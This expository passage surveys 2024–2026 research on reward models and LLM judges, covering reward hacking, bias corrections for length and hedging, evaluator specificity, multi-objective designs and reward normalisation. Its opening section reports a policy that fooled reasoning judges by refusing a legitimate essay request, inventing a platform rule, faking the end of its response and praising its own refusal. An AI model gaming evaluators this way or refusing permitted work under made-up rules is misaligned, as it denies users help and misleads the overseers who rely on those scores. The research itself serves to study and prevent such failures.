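Some policies succeed by finding answers that a judge scores far too highly, even though the judge's instructions and training cover the relevant criteria. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example when they compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

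The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that scored answers from 0 to 9 under instructions covering instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples, and trained the reasoning judges to imitate its written reasoning as well. They then trained three small chat models against these judges.

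Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking. Most reached the highest possible score from their training judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The policies trained against reasoning judges also scored highly with the gold standard, but their answers showed that the scores were misleading. One policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it cited a supposed platform rule against writing essays. It then added a line suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

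The trick worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still did not detect it.

Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers poorly predicted the results of training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that received a rubric for every prompt but did not reason scored 89.7, the highest in the study. Policies trained against it still hacked the reward in the usual way. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, but policies trained against it scored well under the gold standard. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the gold standard's written reasoning, the usual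 reward hacking returned. The more successful judges may have learned the gold standard's way of judging, including its tendency to overrate confident refusals.

This case resembles the claim about single-criterion training only in its outcome, a rising score for useless answers. The judges learned to rate overall quality rather than one criterion after another. Missing training is the closest of the four causes, since the judges had probably seen few or no answers of this kind. The case better matches the search for errors described in the last section. The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as one would expect if the policies first had to come across a trick that worked.

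## Does fixing one flaw at a time create another, and would a benchmark show it?

Correcting one flaw in a reward can make another worse, and a benchmark with a fixed set of answers may not show it. Developers tend to notice flaws one at a time, often after a policy has exploited them, so they correct them one at a time. The main experiment on this problem edits a reward model's scores without changing the model, so it is only an analogue of sequential training. It tests the policy and quality links but not the evaluator link.

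### Subtracting one feature from the score

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study corrections that target a single feature of an answer, such as its length. They call it reward bias substitution when a policy stops exploiting the corrected feature and exploits a related one instead.

To measure how much a score depends on each feature, they approximate it with a weighted sum:

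score ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + gₖφₖ

Each φ is a feature of the answer, such as length or expressed confidence. The weights are those that give the smallest average squared error over a set of test answers. The weight gᵢ is the score's *linear reliance* on feature i, and the standard correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

edited score = score − gᵢφᵢ

If an extra 100 words adds half a point when the other features stay the same, the correction subtracts half a point per 100 words. On the test answers, the corrected score no longer relies on length and relies on the other features as much as before. But these weights hold only for those answers. A policy trained on the corrected score will write different answers, and on those the score may still reward length or penalise it.

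Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the edited score. They ask whether true quality changed, and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about quality once you know the other features.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
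|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A side effect counts whether it is good or bad. If a length correction improved quality and also made the policy less overconfident, it would be a contaminated success, even though most developers would welcome the result.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

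For their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. The reward model stayed frozen throughout, and the policy's reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

with λ at 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds, for 600 steps. They then asked the policies open-ended general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had them state how confident they were in each answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, served as a check on general ability.

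| Measure | Original model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Answers were 17% shorter with the stronger penalty than with no penalty, and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when a user questioned it, showed no clear trend.

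The gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because its accuracy fell by 15 points. Its stated confidence rose by only 4 points, although Lamparth and colleagues say the policy became overconfident.

Confidence may have risen because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on correct answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The hedge lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Dropping a hedge therefore tends to raise the score and also shortens the answer, so the reward model and the penalty both push the policy to drop hedges. This doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because removing a hedge does not make a correct answer wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's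 preference for confidence drove the change, or check whether the penalised policies refused more questions.

The reward model also had little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to be sure of with four runs. Only the stronger penalty, which pushed answers well below their original length, did clear damage, and even then the 95% interval for accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. The experiment is good evidence that strong pressure for brevity can harm a quality nobody meant to change, but weaker evidence that merely cancelling a preference for length would do the same.

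### Reward models that learned to dislike long answers

Fein and colleagues describe a case closer to the evaluator link, in which developers changed the reward models' training data. The researchers collected correct and incorrect answers to school maths questions, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a language model pad the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An evaluator that ignores length should prefer the correct answer equally often with or without the padding.

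An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer reward models had the opposite fault and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. That is plausible, but they compared finished models from different developers. To confirm it, someone would have to train the same model with and without the curation.

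### Why a fixed set of answers can't separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark of the usual kind can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. The argument has three premises:

- The benchmark's result depends only on a fixed set of test answers. For each answer it may use the original score, the edited score, every feature and even the true quality.
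- The trained policy depends on the starting model as well as on the score, because the best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the starting model.
- The test answers need not resemble the ones that the starting model writes.

If only the starting model changes, and the test answers and both scores stay the same, the benchmark's result also stays the same, because it depends only on those answers and scores. But the trained policy changes, and can change enough to turn a success into a failure.

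Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, while true quality is accuracy alone. The correction removes length from the score. Each feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. With β at 0.5, the correction lowers average length by 2 and changes the average of each of the other two features by −2 times its correlation with length. The table follows the construction in the proof, except that length and confidence are negatively correlated, so that confidence rises as it did in the experiment.

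| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.0 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Overcorrection |

When a reward model stops rewarding length, accuracy improves if the starting model's longer answers tend to be less accurate, and falls if they tend to be more accurate. The benchmark may not show which will happen, because it contains answers other than the starting model's own, and length and accuracy may be correlated differently in them.

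The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, so benchmarks can still be informative on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained policies on ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The theorem also doesn't apply if the test answers come from the starting model and the researcher knows β. The researcher can then reweight those answers to estimate what the trained policy will do, although the estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

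A second theorem shows that researchers can identify the outcome if they measure true quality and every spurious feature on the outputs of both policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in the averages of these measurements. It is difficult in practice because someone has to judge true quality and decide in advance which features to track. A result that shows no new flaw covers only the tracked features, and if a policy has become overconfident on some questions and too timid on others, the two changes can cancel out in the average.

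Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings don't change, but the policy trains as if β had doubled.

### Corrections that pass one test and fail another

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from a small chat model, had each reward model choose the best, and compared its choices before and after each correction.

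One method estimates how scores rise with length across all the test answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But the reward model only chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The chosen answers got better for two reward models, got worse for two and stayed about the same for one, with changes of less than two points. On maths questions, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

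The other method, from Fein and colleagues, removes the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long answers from short ones. This weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and the chosen answers improved for four of them. For the fifth, the corrected model's choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original model's. The two papers share three authors, so an independent comparison of the methods would be useful.

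Most published work would not reveal such failures. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, including the two they re-tested. Another twelve papers reported better policy outputs but did not track a stated list of other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of policy outputs.

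### Which ranking errors affect training?

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, although some of these errors have little effect on a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from how reinforcement learning uses scores. Answers that score above the policy's current average generally become more likely, and answers that score below it become less likely. If the evaluator ranks two answers wrongly but scores both below the average, training discourages both, and the error may do no harm.

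Their *harm-aware accuracy* therefore counts a pair as correct when

score of the worse answer < the higher of (score of the better answer, policy's average score on that prompt)

Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 5 on average. If an evaluator scores the worse of two answers 4 and the better one 3, it has made an error by the ordinary measure but not by this one. If it scores them 7 and 6, it has made an error by both measures.

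Some evaluator errors can help training. If the policy often writes a fairly good answer and rarely writes the best one, training can concentrate on the fairly good answer for a long time. An evaluator that wrongly gives that answer a low score avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt.

They found a similar effect when a reward adds up criteria. They trained a small model to satisfy two formatting constraints, with half credit for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, but it could learn both if it was rewarded only for satisfying them together. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

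To test harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

Harm-aware accuracy is also a poor test for a lost criterion. An evaluator that has stopped recognising honesty might score both an honest answer and a dishonest one below the policy's average, and rank the dishonest one higher. Harm-aware accuracy would not count this as an error, even though training would then discourage the honest answer too.

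### Different scores for equally good answers

Most benchmarks test whether an evaluator prefers the better of two answers, but few test whether it scores equally good answers alike. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both. *Discriminative ability* is how often the better answer scores higher by more than a small tolerance. *Specificity* is how often two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other. An evaluator with low specificity is *oversensitive*.

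In one example, the prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

The table shows results for four reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 where each question has several right answers. The tolerance is roughly 10% of the spread of scores for that question. The last two columns show results for the same models after Viswanathan and colleagues grouped answers with similar scores and gave each group a single score.

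| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM as their main measure of true quality, but it was the least specific of the four. Some of the weak correlations in their study may therefore be due to ArmoRM measuring quality poorly, although they saw similar trends with another reward model and with a GPT judge.

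Oversensitivity matters because a policy can raise its score by changing something that makes no difference to quality. Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on pairs in which 80% or 90% of the labels depended on following instructions. In the rest, both answers were equally correct and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". With the 80% mixture, policies first got better at the task, then got worse as they filled their answers with hedges. The decline was smaller with the 90% mixture. Grouping the scores reduced the hedging and protected task performance.

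Grouping could also hide a criterion that still has a small effect on the evaluator's score. In the earlier example of an outweighed criterion, a one-point lead on that criterion added only 0.1 to the score. If grouping treats a gap that small as a tie, the evaluator can no longer detect one-point differences on that criterion.

### A test to run after every stage

A developer who trains an evaluator in stages can build a set of matched pairs for each criterion before training starts, rewriting both answers in each pair as Reber and colleagues do. Pairs that differ only in ways that don't affect quality, such as rewording, would test specificity.

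The developer also has to guess which irrelevant features the evaluator might reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates this by generating possible explanations for a reward model's scores and using edited answers to filter them. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six candidate features that a policy might exploit.

Researchers should run every test on the evaluator before training and again after each stage, and report the results separately. If accuracy rises by 3 points on five criteria and falls by 6 on a sixth, the average still rises by 1.5 points. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a separate figure for each of 12 biases. Researchers should also report the spread of the evaluator's scores at each stage, to catch changes in scale.

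Matched pairs can't show whether other criteria outweigh the one being tested, so the developer also needs answers that vary freely. Best-of-n sampling takes little compute: the developer samples, say, 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and has the old and new evaluators each choose one. People or an independent judge then grade the chosen answers on every criterion. Both evaluators choose from the same answers, so any consistent difference in the grades comes from the evaluators. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two unrelated starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

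Choosing the best of 64 answers is still a weaker test than training a policy. It gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the starting model, while a long training run can go much further and reach rare mistakes that the sample missed.

### How many pairs does it take?

Suppose accuracy on one criterion falls from 67% to 61%, about the loss that Bhandari and colleagues measured for harmlessness on Anthropic's data. If the developer tests each checkpoint on its own independent sample of pairs, the number of pairs needed per checkpoint is approximately

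n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.2211 + 0.2379) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 1,000

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Detecting a fall of 3 points would take about 3,900 pairs per checkpoint. With 100 pairs, about as many as several RewardBench sets each contain, the developer could reliably detect only a fall of about 19 points.

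Testing both checkpoints on the same pairs requires fewer pairs, because differences in difficulty between pairs cancel out. If 10% of pairs go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, about 300 pairs are enough to detect the 6-point fall. Testing several criteria raises the number needed, since each test is another chance of a false alarm. With six criteria and independent samples, a simple correction raises the requirement from 1,000 pairs to about 1,540 for each criterion.

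Several edits of the same answer are not independent either, because an evaluator that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 450 independent ones, and the developer would need about 2,200 pairs to match 1,000 independent ones.

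## Which designs keep several criteria in view?

Testing after each stage can show that an evaluator has lost a criterion, but not restore it. Developers can try to prevent the loss by training on all the criteria together, by giving each criterion its own output or evaluator, or by changing the preference data or the rubric. Each approach has helped in at least some settings, but all still require weighing the criteria against one another. Researchers have applied later single-criterion training to only one of the designs below, jointly trained reward models.

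### Training on all the criteria together

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on mixed data could learn to favor a helpful answer when the request is ordinary and a polite refusal when it is harmful. They suggest that the model may first classify the conversation and then score the reply by the standard that fits. Larger models were less affected by an uneven mixture. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion).

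The mixed models among the 54 that Tanwar and Atanasova trained look much worse. The researchers measured what they call behavioural retention:

retention = cases that the mixed model and at least one single-criterion model got right ÷ cases that at least one single-criterion model got right

The mixed models retained 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, but these figures exaggerate the loss. If two single-criterion models guess on a set of pairs, at least one will be right on 75% of them, and a mixed model that also guesses will "retain" half of those, although no model has learned anything. The measure also counts answers that were right by luck. On LLMBar's Neighbor set, the harmless-only models scored 74%, probably because they marked down polished replies. Retention there was only 24%, but a developer loses little when that tendency disappears. On AlpacaEval Easy,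 the helpful-only models had learned something useful, and the mixed models scored 88%, one point higher than they did.

The mixed models did worse on dangerous requests, preferring the refusal on only 42% of RewardBench's Refusals Dangerous pairs, compared with 96% for the harmless-only models.

Model size explains part of this. The table compares the mixed models with the single-criterion models trained from the same base. The third column is the average held-out accuracy of the two single-criterion models minus that of the mixed model. The retention columns are averages of the results Tanwar and Atanasova report for each task.

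| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy lost by mixing | Retention, helpfulness tasks | Retention, harmlessness tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 6.1 points | 58% | 53% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 4.0 points | 59% | 65% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 1.0 point | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 4.8 points | 53% | 59% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 3.5 points | 57% | 64% |
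| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 5.9 points | 50% | 61% |

In the SmolLM2 family, mixing did less harm as the models grew, and almost none at the largest size. On the dangerous requests, the mixed SmolLM2 models preferred the refusal 15%, 36% and 69% of the time, from smallest to largest. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend, though the mixed GPT-2 large models varied far more between seeds than the others.

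Bai and colleagues' largest model was about 30 times the size of the largest SmolLM2 model, which probably explains some of its better results. Six small models aren't enough to tell how much, and the two studies also differ in other ways. Bai and colleagues gave their models an extra round of preference training beforehand, and their mixing experiments used held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data. On that easier kind of test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model also lost only one point.

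Mixing also made the models less confident in both studies. Bai and colleagues' helpful-only models were well calibrated when predicting human choices, while the mixed ones were slightly underconfident, with margins too small for how often they were right. Smaller margins affect a policy like a larger β does, so a developer who switches to a mixed reward model may need to adjust the KL penalty.

### Adjusting the mixture during training

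A fixed mixture can neglect a criterion that has few comparisons or is hard to learn. The hybrid sampling that Wu and colleagues used for Hummer corrects for this as training goes on. It starts with an equal share of each batch for every criterion. Every 128 steps, it measures the reward model's accuracy on each criterion and updates the shares:

new share = old share + η × (average accuracy − accuracy on this criterion)

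It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The constant η sets the speed of adjustment. Here is one update for three criteria with η at 0.5 and the batch size of 128 that the researchers used:

| Criterion | Accuracy | Old share | New share | Pairs in the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 80% | 0.333 | 0.283 | 36 |
| Empathy | 70% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 42 |
| Tone | 60% | 0.333 | 0.383 | 49 |

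The shares keep moving until the accuracies are equal, which can be a problem if one criterion is harder or has noisier labels. If the accuracies in this example never changed, the share for depth would turn negative on the seventh update, and the published rule sets no minimum share.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a version of Hummer in which tone and specificity had a tenth as many comparisons as the other criteria. Mixing the data without balancing gave poor results on those two. Sampling all six criteria equally reached only 70% to 95% of the performance of hybrid sampling.

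The benefit was smaller on the ordinary dataset. Hybrid sampling raised the score on RewardBench from 68.6% to 71.5%, but it reduced the typical loss from later narrow training only slightly, from 3.8 points to 3.3.

### Several outputs from one model

A multi-objective reward model gives a separate score for each criterion, so a developer can see when one of them falls. It usually learns from ratings, which preserve more information than comparisons. Converting ratings to comparisons would give the same label, "the second is better", to a pair of replies rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3.

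Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM this way in two stages. They began with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work, already trained on comparisons, and froze it. In the first stage, they fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from the frozen model's internal state. In the second, they trained a small gating network that reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count. Its weights are never negative and add up to 1. A question about a dangerous chemical can give safety a large weight, and a maths problem can give it almost none. The final score is

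score = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity)

where rᵢ is the predicted rating on criterion i and gᵢ is its weight. The researchers subtract some of the verbosity rating because most of the other ratings rose with it. They chose each λᵢ to bring the rank correlation with verbosity to zero on UltraFeedback. As with the length corrections that Lamparth and colleagues studied, a policy trained on the score may write answers for which the correction no longer holds.

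ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network. The gains were mostly on difficult chat questions (from 65.1% to 76.8%) and reasoning (from 86.4% to 97.3%), while accuracy on easy chat questions fell by 2.5 points. Some of the improvement may come from the additional ratings and comparisons rather than the separate outputs. Wang and colleagues did not report training a policy on the scores.

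The frozen network has an advantage that they did not test. A developer could add a twentieth criterion without changing the other 19 predictions, because in a linear regression the weights for one output depend only on the ratings for that output. However, the linear layer can use only what the frozen network already encodes. If the original training removed information about honesty, for instance, no new output can recover it.

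ODIN (2024), by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, uses separate outputs to remove the influence of reply length. It trains two linear layers that share one network, one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. It then discards the length layer and trains the policy on the other. This addresses only length, so a policy may exploit another feature instead.

### Learning from comparisons and ratings together

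Ratings on several criteria are expensive, so multi-objective reward models often have less training data and judge less accurately than ordinary ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds at once on a shared network. One output gives an overall score and learns from comparisons, and a group of outputs predicts the ratings:

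loss = Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons + squared error on the ratings

Both losses change the shared network. The researchers hoped that the ratings would teach it finer distinctions, and that the more plentiful comparisons would make up for the shortage of ratings.

They offer two theorems in support. The first concerns the average of the predicted ratings:

average rating ≥ c × overall score − ε

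They conclude that a high overall score guarantees a respectable average. But a reply can have a respectable average and still fail completely on one criterion, as with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0, which average 3. The theorem also assumes that the network's internal states are bounded, and in that case some ε always satisfies the inequality. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem does not establish.

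The second theorem is that, with enough data, joint training predicts both the overall score and the ratings more accurately than training on either alone. It assumes that a single true set of network parameters suits both tasks, so each kind of data helps to estimate it. The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness leave open whether one network can serve conflicting criteria.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset, then optimised against them on prompts from another, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. Every rated reply in this test also appeared in the comparison data, so joint training added labels but no new text.

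With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the gold score rose steadily for the jointly trained reward model under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. ODIN's gold score rose modestly under best-of-n sampling but fell under reinforcement learning. Combining the scores of two separately trained models, one for the overall score and one for the ratings, worked well under reinforcement learning but did worse than the ordinary reward model under best-of-n sampling. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poorer result to the weaker of the two models.

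With a 7-billion-parameter base, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking, but joint training still gave better results. Policies trained on the overall score alone did about as well as those trained on the average of both kinds of output, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by changing the shared network.

With the 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller datasets, joint training also raised the average RewardBench accuracy of the rating outputs from 66.0% to 79.9%. With the larger datasets, the average rose from 76.3% to 80.7%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 65.1% to 61.0%. The policy experiments used a single score as the gold standard, so they can't show whether any one criterion got worse.

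### Separate evaluators, and how the weights can undo them

Using a separate evaluator for each criterion prevents training on one criterion from causing forgetting of another, because training one evaluator can't change another's weights. But someone still has to combine the scores into one reward, and the combination can cause the same harm as an evaluator that has lost sensitivity to a criterion.

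Suppose two accurate evaluators score a pair of replies on honesty and helpfulness. Reply A gets 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for helpfulness, and reply B gets 0.3 and 0.7.

| Weight on honesty | Weight on helpfulness | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.62 | B |

In the last row, B wins because it is slightly more helpful, although it is much less honest. The honesty evaluator is working correctly, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem. The same can happen in ArmoRM, whose gating network learns its weights from people's overall choices. If the people who compared the replies seldom checked facts, the network may learn to give honesty little weight. Because the scores are separate, a developer can still find the cause and change the weight without new preference data.

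Meta avoided a weighted sum when it trained Llama 2. Its safety and helpfulness models each gave a score between 0 and 1, and the reward switched between them:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is marked as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

A very helpful reply can't make up for a safety score of 0.12 under this rule, because the helpfulness score no longer counts. But the reward depends on only one criterion at a time. On a risky prompt, a curt refusal and a thoughtful explanation of the danger get the same reward if they are equally safe. On an ordinary prompt, equally helpful replies get the same reward whether their safety score is 0.16 or 0.99.

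The two scores also don't share a scale. On an ordinary prompt, a safe but useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets less reward than an unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.14. Meta reported that on its safety test set, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of unsafe replies, and that 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. Its results for the finished models do not isolate the effect of the rule.

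Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), let the weights change during training. They observed that each component of a combined reward is a useful guide only up to some level, after which raising it further makes the outputs worse. Their method sets that level as a limit for each reward. In simplified form, it updates each weight by

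new weight = old weight + η × (limit − current average reward)

With a limit of 2, a policy average of 2.5 and an η of 0.2, a weight of 1.0 falls to 0.9. The update reduces the weight of a reward that has passed its limit and increases the weight of one still below it, much as hybrid sampling gives more data to a weak criterion. In tests on a small dialogue model, this adjustment improved the final quality of the outputs.

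Finding the limits requires an independent measure of quality, at least for a while. The limits also depend on how the rewards are correlated, so a developer can't set each one separately. Zhang and colleagues add that constrained methods are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.

### Normalising each reward separately

Even well-chosen weights can lose their intended effect inside the training algorithm. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages that answer.

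Summing rewards over criteria can hide how many of them an answer met. Suppose each of two criteria is worth one point, and the policy writes two answers to each prompt. On the first prompt, one answer meets both criteria and the other meets neither. On the second prompt, one answer meets only the first criterion and the other meets neither.

| Prompt | Total rewards | Advantages, total normalised | Advantages, each criterion normalised and then added |
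|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +2 and −2 |
| Second | 1 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

GRPO ordinarily adds the rewards together before normalising them within each group, so it can encourage the winning answers from two groups equally even when one scored twice as high. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this by normalising each reward within the group before adding them. SK Telecom also normalised its rewards separately when it trained A.X K2.

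Normalising each criterion separately can also hide a difference. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1 for accuracy and 3.00 for style, and an inaccurate one scores 0 and 3.01. The totals are 4.00 and 3.01, so ordinary normalisation favours the accurate answer. Normalised separately, accuracy contributes +1 and −1 and style contributes −1 and +1, so the two answers tie because a trivial difference in style counts as much as a complete difference in accuracy. A developer can reduce this risk by ignoring differences below some minimum size. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that GDPO is meant to give the policy a more detailed signal, not to prevent reward hacking.

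### Training on edits to one quality at a time

Another approach changes the reward model's training data and leaves its structure alone. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues do this with Crome, a method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). A language model lists the qualities that an answer to a question should be judged on, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The original and edited answers form a pair that differs mainly in that quality. Crome also adds pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties, to teach the reward model to ignore such differences.

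Training the two-input scorer on new pairs that matched on the old criterion left that criterion's weight unchanged. Crome's edits might therefore help prevent a model from forgetting an old criterion, though they would not prevent a new one from outweighing it.

Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and its advantage held in best-of-n sampling as the number of answers grew. Its weak point is the editing, because a rewrite can also change other features, as Reber and colleagues found. Crome also can't teach a quality that the language model leaves off its list.

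### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Rubric-based judges need different remedies, because policies can exploit a fixed list of criteria even if the judge never changes. Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at every training step, always leaving at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. The judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method needs no extra calls.

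Randomly removing criteria during training is meant to make shortcuts less reliable. If a policy learns to open every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, that habit no longer earns reward at every step. Similar criteria can weaken the effect. If three criteria reward much the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time, so the researchers also tried removing similar criteria as a block.

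They trained models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last column gives the highest score that the run without dropout reached at any step.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed | Peak without dropout |
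|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

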